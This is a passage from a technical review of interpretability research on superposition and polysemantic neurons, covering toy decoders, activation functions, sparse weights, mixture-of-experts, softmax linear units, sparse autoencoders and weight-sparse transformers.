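This cancellation may also explain the extra neuron, which Jermyn and colleagues could not account for. With a single input number z, one always-active neuron can output z + b but not z alone. A second neuron can compute −z + b, and half the difference between the two is z. Similarly, copying m input numbers without leftover constants takes m + 1 always-active neurons. This matches the counts of 65 and 33 for the first two networks, but gives 129 for the third, where the count was 130. A bias above 0.05 is only a rough way to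 identify these neurons, so the count could be off by one.

Jermyn and colleagues also found neurons with biases close to zero whose purpose they did not understand. These neurons have small weights and add little to the output.

### Networks with the same loss and no known algorithm

This analysis covers only the decoders with the most monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues expected a similar approach to work for the absolute value task but were less hopeful about the highly polysemantic decoders, which reach essentially the same loss. They did not find the algorithm those decoders use by reordering the neurons and features to look for a pattern, comparing the neurons' responses, holding neurons at fixed values or switching on several features at once.

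A purely linear map removes at most an eighth of the loss of a network that outputs only zeros. By the estimate above, one well-placed threshold per feature removes about three fifths. If the monosemantic networks come close to three fifths, so do the polysemantic ones, because their loss is equal. In that case, the polysemantic networks cannot just be a larger version of the linear group and must also use their ReLUs to separate features from interference.

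No later work seems to have explained these networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explained a 50-neuron network, but it is a poor match because each of its features mainly uses a few neurons, while most of the polysemantic neurons here respond to most of the 512 features.

The closest case that has been explained is the network in *Compressed Computation* that computes the AND of every pair of 100 inputs. Every neuron contributes to every output, even when there are 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own neuron. A typical neuron has a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern in which inputs get which weight. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others, as in the random layer of Hänni and colleagues.

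With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, a single active input produces 0.15 in both a group of neurons that the network adds and a group that it subtracts, so the two cancel. When both inputs are active, only the neurons with two positive weights respond, at 0.25, and nothing cancels their output. Other active inputs disturb these values, but averaging over many neurons reduces the error, so the network benefits from spreading each calculation over the whole layer. The polysemantic decoders might average over many mixed neurons in a similar way. However, their inputs are already in superposition, and they have to recover continuous strengths. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on them.

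Researchers have made more progress on why the learning rate affects which solution training finds. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) studied a small ReLU network trained to detect whether the one active coordinate in a noisy list of 200 is positive or negative. A good solution needs a negative bias to filter out the noise. The bias hardly moved at learning rates below about 0.0006, but above that it became clearly negative and accuracy on new data improved. The networks with lower learning rates trained for proportionally more steps, so longer effective training does not explain the difference.

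Ahn and colleagues proved that a simplified version of this network has a sharp threshold in the learning rate. Above it, each step overshoots and the output weights swing back and forth. Meanwhile the bias falls, which makes the loss less sensitive to those weights until the swings die out. Below it, the weights settle without swinging and the bias stays close to zero.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports a related effect in a ReLU network with 100 neurons that fits a curve through 12 points. Training with large steps and then reducing them produced a curve with fewer bends and left more neurons inactive. Jermyn and colleagues also reduced the learning rate during training, so their runs with high initial rates followed a roughly similar schedule.

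Neither experiment used the feature decoder, and both explain how training selects a solution rather than what the polysemantic networks compute. But they suggest that the bias shift worked for the decoder at every learning rate because the biases start out negative, so training doesn't need large steps to push them down.

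## Changing the architecture: activation functions, extra neurons and experts

Giving every feature its own neuron takes a lot of computation, because a dense layer computes all its neurons on every input. In the feature decoder of Jermyn and colleagues, each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so a layer of 1,024 neurons needs about 590,000 multiplications per input. Most of these multiplications are for neurons that output zero, since with thresholds near 0.4 and p = 1/64, only about 20 of the 500 or so monosemantic neurons respond to a typical input.

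Superposition lets features share neurons, so Elhage and colleagues expected that a network without it would need many more neurons to perform equally well. They also pointed out that the real constraint is computation, and that an architecture can add neurons without adding computation in proportion.

### Activation functions

Changing the activation function changes what the neurons do and adds almost no computation. Scherlis and colleagues compared squaring, ReLU and GELU in their own small network, which adds up its neurons' outputs to compute a single number, and in the small autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. They gave each network six features and either three or five dimensions, and varied p and the importance of one feature.

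Their own network behaved similarly with all three activation functions. But whenever they changed the activation function, they changed the target in the same way, so squaring neurons had to compute a sum of squares and ReLU neurons a sum of ReLUs. The comparison therefore doesn't show the effect of changing the activation function alone.

In the autoencoder, the target stays the same and the activation function acts on the readout. Sachan's replication had already suggested that some functions produce more polysemanticity than others in this model. Two features represented by opposite unit vectors illustrate a possible reason. When one feature is active at full strength, the readout for the other is −1 before the activation function is applied. ReLU turns this into 0, GELU into −0.16 and squaring into 1, so opposite pairs work well with ReLU, slightly less well with GELU and badly with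 squaring. Squaring, like cubing, shrinks small overlaps, so it should favour many small overlaps over opposite pairs. Scherlis and colleagues published phase diagrams for the three functions but did not rank them by how much polysemanticity they produce.

Features share dimensions over a narrower range of importance in the network that computes a single number than in the other network. The theory gives this range exactly for squaring neurons. With six features, three neurons and a coefficient of 1 for five of the features, the sixth feature gets its own dimension once its coefficient reaches 2.5, however sparse the features are. At p = 0.1, a coefficient of 2.1 is enough, and the network drops the feature if its coefficient is below 0.18.

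In the autoencoder with three dimensions, by contrast, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with five dimensions. The number of opposite pairs probably explains the difference. Three dimensions hold exactly three pairs, enough for all six features. If the important feature had its own dimension, the other five would have to fit into a plane, which holds only four directions without positive overlaps. The resulting overlap would cause errors even when only one feature is active, whereas sharing a dimension harms the important feature only when its partner is active too. Sharing remains better until the feature is about 50 times as important as the others, by a rough estimate for a ReLU readout and p = 0.01. With five dimensions, the important feature can have its own dimension and still leave plenty of room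 for the rest.

The activation function also affects how to train a network. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias only rescales its activation, but GELU bends over a fixed range and reaches its lowest value at an input of about −0.75. Jermyn and colleagues found that a starting bias of about −1, just below that point, worked best in their GELU decoders, but they could not explain why. They recommend starting with weights small enough that each neuron's inputs are small compared with the range over which GELU bends. They also tried softmax linear units, an activation function designed to make language models' neurons easier to interpret, but stopped without a clear result because these units behaved so differently.

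### Wide layers with fewer connections

Another way to add neurons without increasing computation is to give each one fewer weights. Jermyn and colleagues randomly kept each possible connection in their decoder with the same probability, and fixed the selection during training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation.

Missing connections make a decoder neuron's reading of its feature noisier, because the random projection spreads every feature over all 64 input numbers. If a neuron reads along its feature's direction but keeps only a fraction q of its incoming connections, its signal shrinks to q of the original, while the typical interference shrinks only to √q. Interference is therefore 1/√q times as large relative to the signal. With half the connections, this ratio grows by 41%, as if the layer had 32 input numbers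 instead of 64. Two neurons with complementary halves of the connections would together receive the whole signal, but each would apply its ReLU to a noisier reading before the network could combine them.

Kong and colleagues got the opposite result by splitting neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. After 25 passes through the training data, they divided each neuron's incoming weights among two or four copies and removed the smallest weights in the network to make room for the copies' outgoing weights. They then trained the split and unsplit networks for another 25 passes. The extra training matters because splitting changes the outputs. If two inputs contribute 2 and −1, one ReLU neuron gives 1, but separate copies give 2 and 0.

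Kong and colleagues also tested the split on images, where nobody knows the true features. One task was to sort photographs into 100 categories, using numerical descriptions from a trained model called CLIP. As a control, they gave each copy the same number of weights but chose them independently, so that copies could overlap and miss some inputs altogether. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

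| Neurons before the split | No split | Independent random choice | Each weight to one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

The gains are large for very small networks and almost disappear at 128 neurons. They also grow when the network has more to represent. With ten neurons, splitting the weights at random added 0.8 percentage points for 40 categories and 5.9 for 100. Grouping the weights by estimated features worked no better than splitting them at random.

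The control suggests one reason for the conflict with Jermyn and colleagues. Independent random connections, which resemble theirs, helped networks of up to 16 neurons but made larger ones perform worse than they did without splitting. If four copies each kept a random quarter of the original neuron's weights, about 32% of its inputs would reach none of the copies, whereas dividing the weights among the copies ensures that every input reaches one.

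The experiments also differ in how much a network can gain from more neurons. Kong and colleagues mostly started with too few, whereas Jermyn and colleagues wanted to widen layers that already had a neuron for every feature, where more neurons hardly lower the loss. In the task with eight conditions, a neuron needs only four inputs to detect a condition, so it can lose most of its connections without harm. That cannot explain the gains on images, because features in CLIP's output are probably spread over many numbers too. The measure of success may also matter, since a classifier only has to give the right category the highest score, while squared error penalises any added noise. Nobody seems to have tried Kong and colleagues' split on the feature decoder, which would show whether the method or the task explains the different results.

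### Whether splitting made the neurons clearer

Kong and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to less interference between features. They estimate how often one neuron receives all the inputs of two different conditions, which together have eight inputs. If each copy of a neuron keeps a random half of the inputs, it has about a 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of keeping all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so the number of such collisions falls to 1/128 of its original value.

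The same arithmetic shows a problem with this explanation. Each copy has only about a 5% chance of receiving all four inputs of a given condition. After a random split of eight neurons into sixteen, three or four of the eight conditions should on average have no neuron that receives all their inputs. Accuracy still rose by ten points, so the network must have combined neurons that each detect part of a condition. Fewer collisions may also have helped, even though not every condition got its own neuron.

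The measures of polysemanticity are also less direct than a count of monosemantic neurons. For eight conditions, the sum of the feature dimensionalities rose from 3.9 to 7.0 when the researchers kept each condition's inputs together and to 6.8 when they divided them at random. But random directions become more nearly perpendicular as dimensions are added, and eight of them would give a sum of about 4.3 with 8 neurons, 5.6 with 16 and 6.6 with 32. The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, but dividing two neurons' inputs into random halves halves the expected similarity between their parts even without further training.

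The weights are better evidence. The split that kept each condition's inputs together raised the number of conditions with a clear weight pattern from four to all eight, whereas a random split produced more broken patterns. The method therefore improves accuracy even when the features are unknown, but its clearest gain in monosemanticity requires knowing them.

*DUNE* (2026) proposes a method for splitting neurons that aims to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. It uses clustering to find the concepts that activate a neuron, then creates one copy of the neuron for each concept. Each incoming weight goes to the copy or group of copies for whose concepts it clearly matters most. If none stands out, all the copies share the weight equally. The method doesn't need a list of the true features, but the copies can only be as clear as the clusters.

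### Running only some of the neurons

A mixture-of-experts network divides its neurons into blocks, called experts, and runs only some of them on each input. A small layer called a router selects which experts to run. Elhage and colleagues give the example that neurons for German do not need to run on French text. If one expert in ten runs on each input, the network can have ten times as many neurons for about the same computation.

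Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts networks would have less superposition. They began with an idealised network that spends computation only on active neurons. Suppose two independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, share a neuron. The neuron is active on 1.99% of inputs. Two separate neurons would be active on 1% each, or 2% in total, so sharing saves almost no computation. The small saving comes from inputs with both features, where sharing causes interference. In an ordinary layer, sharing makes use of neurons that would otherwise be idle most of the time. A mixture of experts avoids spending computation on idle neurons, so sharing benefits it less.

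Their preliminary comparisons of loss reduction per activation supported this idea, although superposition did as well as dedicated dimensions in the limit. Real experts are further from the ideal because their neurons run in blocks. If an expert holds ten independent features, each active with probability 0.01, at least one is active on about 10% of inputs. With 100 features, this rises to 63%, so the expert has to run most of the time. The savings therefore depend on grouping features that tend to occur together.

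### Experts in a toy model

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction directly in a small network. Each expert is a ReLU output model with its own weights and biases. The router scores every expert, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the reconstructions from the highest-scoring experts. The main comparison used 100 equally important, independent features and 20 dimensions in total.

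| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts that run | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | (no experts) | (no experts) | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Chaudhari and colleagues found, as predicted, that the dense network stored the most features per dimension and that this number fell towards one as they added experts. However, the dense network had a lower loss than the networks with experts at every value of p, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The paper's suggestion that experts make networks more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is therefore too strong.

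This comparison holds the total number of dimensions fixed, so it differs somewhat from the one Elhage and colleagues had in mind. The networks with experts use only a quarter or a fifth as many dimensions on each input. The features are also independent, so those active in one input often belong to different experts. At p = 0.1, an input has about ten active features, while a single expert in the four-expert network has five dimensions.

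In a second set of experiments, which came closer to equal computation, Chaudhari and colleagues used two or three features and experts with one or two dimensions, ran one expert per input and increased the number of experts. The average loss fell, and many of the experts had much less superposition than the dense network. In each case, one expert specialised in the most important feature. The sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension also became more gradual. The prediction held here without a higher loss, but only in very small networks whose total size grew with the number of experts.

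In all these networks, the router receives the original feature values before any compression, so its choice of expert can give the rest of the network information about which features are active. One network with two features and three one-dimensional experts used one expert for the first feature alone, another for the second alone and the third for both together. Its loss was 0.025, compared with 0.08 for a network that sent everything to one expert. A router inside a larger network receives activations in which the features may already overlap, which may make these cases harder to distinguish.

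With enough experts, a network can in principle avoid superposition entirely. Chaudhari and colleagues prove this by describing a network with one expert for each possible combination of active features, in which every expert has enough dimensions for its own combination. For 100 features with up to five active at once, this would require about 75 million experts.

### Less superposition without clear neurons

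The features-per-dimension score leaves some doubt about how cleanly the experts stored their features. It is the sum of the squared lengths of an expert's feature directions, divided by the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, five perpendicular unit vectors and twenty overlapping vectors, each with a squared length of ¼, both score 1. In a separate experiment with equally important features, the experts placed all of them in superposition.

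The trend across the three networks with experts is also uncertain. To average over experts, the formula weights each one by how much the network uses it and divides by the number that run. The paper describes the weights both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average share of the output. If they are shares of the output, they already add up to 1, and the formula needlessly divides the scores of the three networks by 1, 2 and 5, which could account for part of the decline. This does not affect the comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts, since only one of the four runs at a time.

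Counting individual features gives a more modest result. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature without overlap, 387 stored one and 152 stored two or more, for an average of 0.7 per expert. When the researchers initialized the router to send each expert its own group of features, the average rose to 1.0. The features that experts stored without overlap were mainly the most important ones in their initial groups.

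Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, and their experts apply no activation function to the compressed vector. The experiments therefore test superposition but do not show whether single neurons become easier to interpret.

Training may also favour superposition within experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a router can gain by sending very different subjects to the same expert, because their features rarely occur together and can therefore share neurons. Training also usually penalises uneven use of experts. If a small batch of text covers only a few subjects, this penalty spreads each subject over many experts, so an expert could serve several unrelated subjects and still mix their features. The toy experiments could not test this argument because their features were independent and did not form subjects.

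Early evidence from language models is more favourable to the prediction. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could detect a concept from one neuron or from several. Classifiers using one neuron often did almost as well as those using several in experts, but often did poorly in dense models. This suggests that experts concentrate concepts in fewer neurons. A neuron that detects one concept well may still respond to others that the test did not include.

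## Language models trained for clearer neurons

Researchers at Anthropic tried to train language models with clearer neurons shortly before publishing their toy models. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between tokens (words or word fragments) and feedforward layers then process each token separately. The neurons are the units of the feedforward layers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave these neurons a new activation function and rated how easy they were to interpret.

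### Softmax linear units

Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies a neuron's input z by a fraction that depends only on z. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the fraction depend on the whole layer:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The fractions for all the neurons add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU also shrinks a feature more when it activates several neurons equally than when it activates only one. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the first becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its length, while the second becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps only a quarter. A feature with its own neuron therefore sends a stronger signal to the next layer.

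On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm after the SoLU, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread. With this addition, models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

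To compare the neurons, some of the researchers read about 20 passages that strongly activated each one, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. One SoLU neuron, for example, responded to numbers only when they counted people. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the researchers found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, they found one for 42% and 33%. They rated only 60 neurons per model, so the difference in the 64-layer models is about five neurons and could be due to chance.

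LayerNorm may have restored performance by allowing superposed features again. If a feature activates many neurons, SoLU makes all their activations small, but LayerNorm enlarges them again. The softmax denominator has no effect on the final output of a model with LayerNorm, because it divides every activation in the layer by the same number.

One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. In the thousand or so passages he checked, weak activations came from unrelated text much more often after LayerNorm than before. The check was informal and he knew which activations he was looking at, but the effect was large. Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone who looked only at activations before LayerNorm could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

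The human ratings could not reveal this problem because they covered only strong activations. In the toy network that computes absolute values, many neurons also had one main feature and responded more weakly to several others. In a later note on their paper, the SoLU researchers said that such ratings are probably a poor guide to designing monosemantic models, particularly when the models are designed to make strong activations clear.

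### Why cross-entropy can favour shared neurons

Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes further attempts to train models with sparse activations, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This limit removed superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic, which the researchers attributed to the loss function.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, and that each feature predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions. The table compares two ways to use the neuron by cross-entropy loss and by squared error.

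| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A for certain | B, C or D, ⅓ each | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, ½ each | C or D, ½ each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The polysemantic neuron has the lower cross-entropy, even though it never has to represent two features at once. The two neurons are equally good under squared error. This agrees with Anthropic's observation that models trained on squared error do not necessarily have the same problem.

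The cross-entropy here equals ln 4 ≈ 1.39 minus the information in the neuron's state. A neuron that is on a quarter of the time carries 0.56 nats, and one that is on half the time carries 0.69, the maximum. If the other three features stayed equally likely, a neuron for A alone would be the better choice once A appeared in more than 40% of inputs. Most features in language are far rarer than that, so a neuron that responds to only one of them carries little information about the next token.

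The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose there are 100 equally likely features and ten neurons, and exactly one neuron is on for each input. If nine neurons each respond to one feature and the tenth responds to the other 91, the cross-entropy is 0.91 ln 91 ≈ 4.1. If each neuron responds to ten features, the cross-entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The squared error is 0.9 in both cases.

Sharing neurons between features still has an advantage when several neurons can be active at once. In the first example, two neurons can distinguish all four features if one is on for A and B and the other is on for A and C. If one neuron were on only for A and the other only for B, the model could not distinguish C from D.

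The example shows that preventing superposition is not enough to make neurons monosemantic when features outnumber them. Anthropic's researchers concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make language models fully monosemantic. The example does not prove this, because it assumes mutually exclusive features and fewer neurons than features. With one neuron for each of the four features, monosemantic neurons would reach a loss of zero.

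### From toy data to features in a large model

Meanwhile, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether they could recover features after training. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from a known set of feature directions, then trained a sparse autoencoder, with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty, to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions.

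To score the result, they found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the similarities:

mean max cosine similarity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, dⱼ),

where wᵢ is the direction of true feature i and dⱼ is the jth learned direction. A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match. The score ignores any learned directions that match nothing, so a high value does not mean that every learned direction is a real feature.

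Sharkey and colleagues found that this very simple method could recover the known features, contrary to some of their expectations, and other researchers later reproduced the toy result. Activations from a language model were harder to work with. In the slides *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey and colleagues recalled that their first language model results differed substantially from the toy results. In early 2023, they tried a tiny language model with 64 neurons per layer and got results that looked much more like the toy ones.

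By the end of that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Anthropic had both applied the method to larger language models. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 learned directions. These autoencoders minimise squared error, so the cross-entropy argument does not apply. Anthropic preferred a simple decoder because a more powerful one might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

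In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained autoencoders with up to 34 million learned features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model much larger than those decoded earlier. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues said that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations. Unlike in the toy test, there was no list of true features to compare it with.

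*Sparse Transformer* offers a partial substitute for that list. Its main language model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer can affect each token. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of data that sparse autoencoders are designed to decompose. Even so, an autoencoder with the right number of units and the right sparsity scored only 0.47 on Sharkey and colleagues' similarity measure. Random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24.

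A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than from the output itself, scored 0.71. It kept its advantage over the autoencoder at other levels of sparsity and with other ways of enforcing sparsity. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder can find directions that reconstruct the output well but differ from the ones the layer uses. Neurons in a real language model also tend to be active together, which may make their directions harder to separate than those of independent toy features.

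### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) returned to training models to be clearer from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they limited the number of nonzero weights more strictly than the number of active neurons. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

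A model with so few connections has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that removing connections from their toy decoder raised the loss too much, but they chose the connections at random and kept them fixed. In the models of Gao and colleagues, which connections survive depends on what the model learns.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone, with the activations of everything else fixed at their average values. They required a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar overall loss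 on code.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes (neurons or other single channels) and nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. An attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the point where the quotation should close. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit.

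A second circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for their description of the circuit, because the description correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs.

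The models were still not fully monosemantic. Some nodes in the quotation circuit had a single meaning across the training set, but others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, several nodes often jointly represented one concept and also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too narrow, or that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful for any model.

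The circuits may also work differently inside the complete model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computations. A small circuit runs with the rest of the model frozen, which never happens in normal use. Gao and colleagues had also found that deleting a circuit severely harmed performance on its task. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but they could still do something different when the other parts are active. Gao and colleagues agree that full confidence would require a stricter test.

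In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing tasks by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. Another language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on different text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

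| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had none. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

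### Sparse neurons and labelled concepts

*Sparse Transformer* limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its model scored 0.866 on the automated interpretability test, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for random guessing. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer of its neurons were enough to retain 95% of the probability the full model gave the correct next word, and the median was 12.

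These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's argument, even though the model had very sparse activations and was trained with cross-entropy loss. The argument applies when neurons are scarce, and this model had 8,192 neurons per layer to learn simple children's stories. A score of 0.866 also means some neurons could still be polysemantic. The test chose passages in proportion to how strongly they activated a neuron, so it gave less weight to the weak activations that had caused problems with SoLU.

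*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) made a very large number of neurons practical by running only a few of them at a time. The design is an extreme form of mixture-of-experts in which each expert is a single neuron. A small network selects eight neurons at a time, and in the biggest models each token used less than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters. The selected neurons have no activation function of their own, and adding ReLU raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.2 to 21.1.

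Schug examined interpretability in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The model often selected similar sets of neurons for similar words. For instance, the sets for characters' names resembled one another and the sets for pronouns. Combinations of neurons therefore carried meaning, but Schug did not measure whether individual neurons were monosemantic.

The largest recent model designed to be interpretable is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. They then added a layer of concepts between the transformer and its final output. Each concept has a direction, so researchers can calculate how much the concept contributed to a prediction, and can also change its strength. A separate,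 unlabelled part of the layer carries information that the library does not cover.

As in a toy model, the researchers know in advance which features they want the concept layer to represent. However, people and software chose these features, which may not match the ones the model would use by itself. The method also does not require the transformer's own neurons to be monosemantic, and they still do most of the computation.

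### The price of clearer units

The table compares what researchers found to be clearer, how large their models were and what the method cost.

| Method | What became clearer | Largest scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | Strong activations of neurons | About 50 billion parameters | Almost none in performance, but some features probably became harder to see |
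| Few weights (Gao and colleagues) | Circuits for simple coding tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model |
| Few active neurons (*Sparse Transformer*) | Neurons and small circuits | Five layers of 8,192 neurons | Eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss |
| One-neuron experts (Schug) | Combinations of neurons, in a small model | 4 billion parameters | None, as predictions improved at equal compute |
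| Concept layer (Madsen and colleagues) | Labelled concepts near the output | 8 billion parameters | A small loss in performance that did not grow with scale |

The methods that reached billions of parameters provide less evidence about individual neurons. The ratings for SoLU left out weak activations, Schug studied interpretability only in a small model, and Steerling-8B makes a separate layer interpretable. The strongest evidence about a model's inner parts comes from much smaller models.

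Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable while scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a model as capable as the best dense ones, partly because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but set a smaller share of the weights to zero. The highest share in its main experiments was 90%, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights.

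Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Training with less compute would lower the scores anyway, so this gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute. The concept layer shifted the scaling results by a small, fixed amount.

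### Which toy-model lessons held

Toy models suggested that extra neurons make it easier to avoid sharing, and the language models support this. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. From 35 small models, *Sparse Transformer* derives an approximate formula for the loss:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by the width of the model's main activation vector, and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, a model can go from 64 active neurons to eight without a higher loss if it has about 2.3 times as many neurons. Width has practical limits, though. In the widest of these models, 23% of the neurons were almost never active when only eight could be active at a time.

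*Toy Models of Superposition* also predicted that preventing superposition would make language models much less efficient, but that the size of the drop would depend on how much computation each extra neuron required. SoLU without LayerNorm and the weight-sparse transformers confirm that the drop in efficiency can be large. Schug's results support the second part of the prediction, since a model can have many more neurons and still make better predictions for the same compute. They do not yet show that a large model of this kind has less superposition.

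Removing superposition was expected to produce monosemantic neurons as well, but it did not in Anthropic's language models. Dropping the less important features is a good solution under squared error, but cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for treating many different features as the same.

This also limits what one can infer from the toy decoders of Jermyn and colleagues. There, negative starting biases only had to steer training between solutions with equal squared error. If cross-entropy makes the polysemantic solution better, a different starting point may not be enough to avoid it. Nobody seems to have tested those biases in a language model or trained the toy decoder on a cross-entropy task. The second experiment would take little compute and would show whether changing the loss alone is enough to undo the result.

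## Toy-model predictions tested on larger networks

Toy models also lead to predictions about ordinary networks, which are not trained to avoid superposition. Three of these predictions depend on the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ between feature directions, which should determine how fast the loss falls as a network gets wider, make the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and create useless connections between features.

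### Why the loss should fall as one over width

Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores many more than m features, each as a unit vector, and only feature i is active, with value 1. The false reading on another output j is wᵢ·wⱼ, which adds (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to the squared error. If one axis lies along wᵢ, then wᵢ·wⱼ is one of the m coordinates of wⱼ. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and for random directions they all have the same average, so (wᵢ·wⱼ)² averages 1/m. Doubling the layer's width therefore halves this average.

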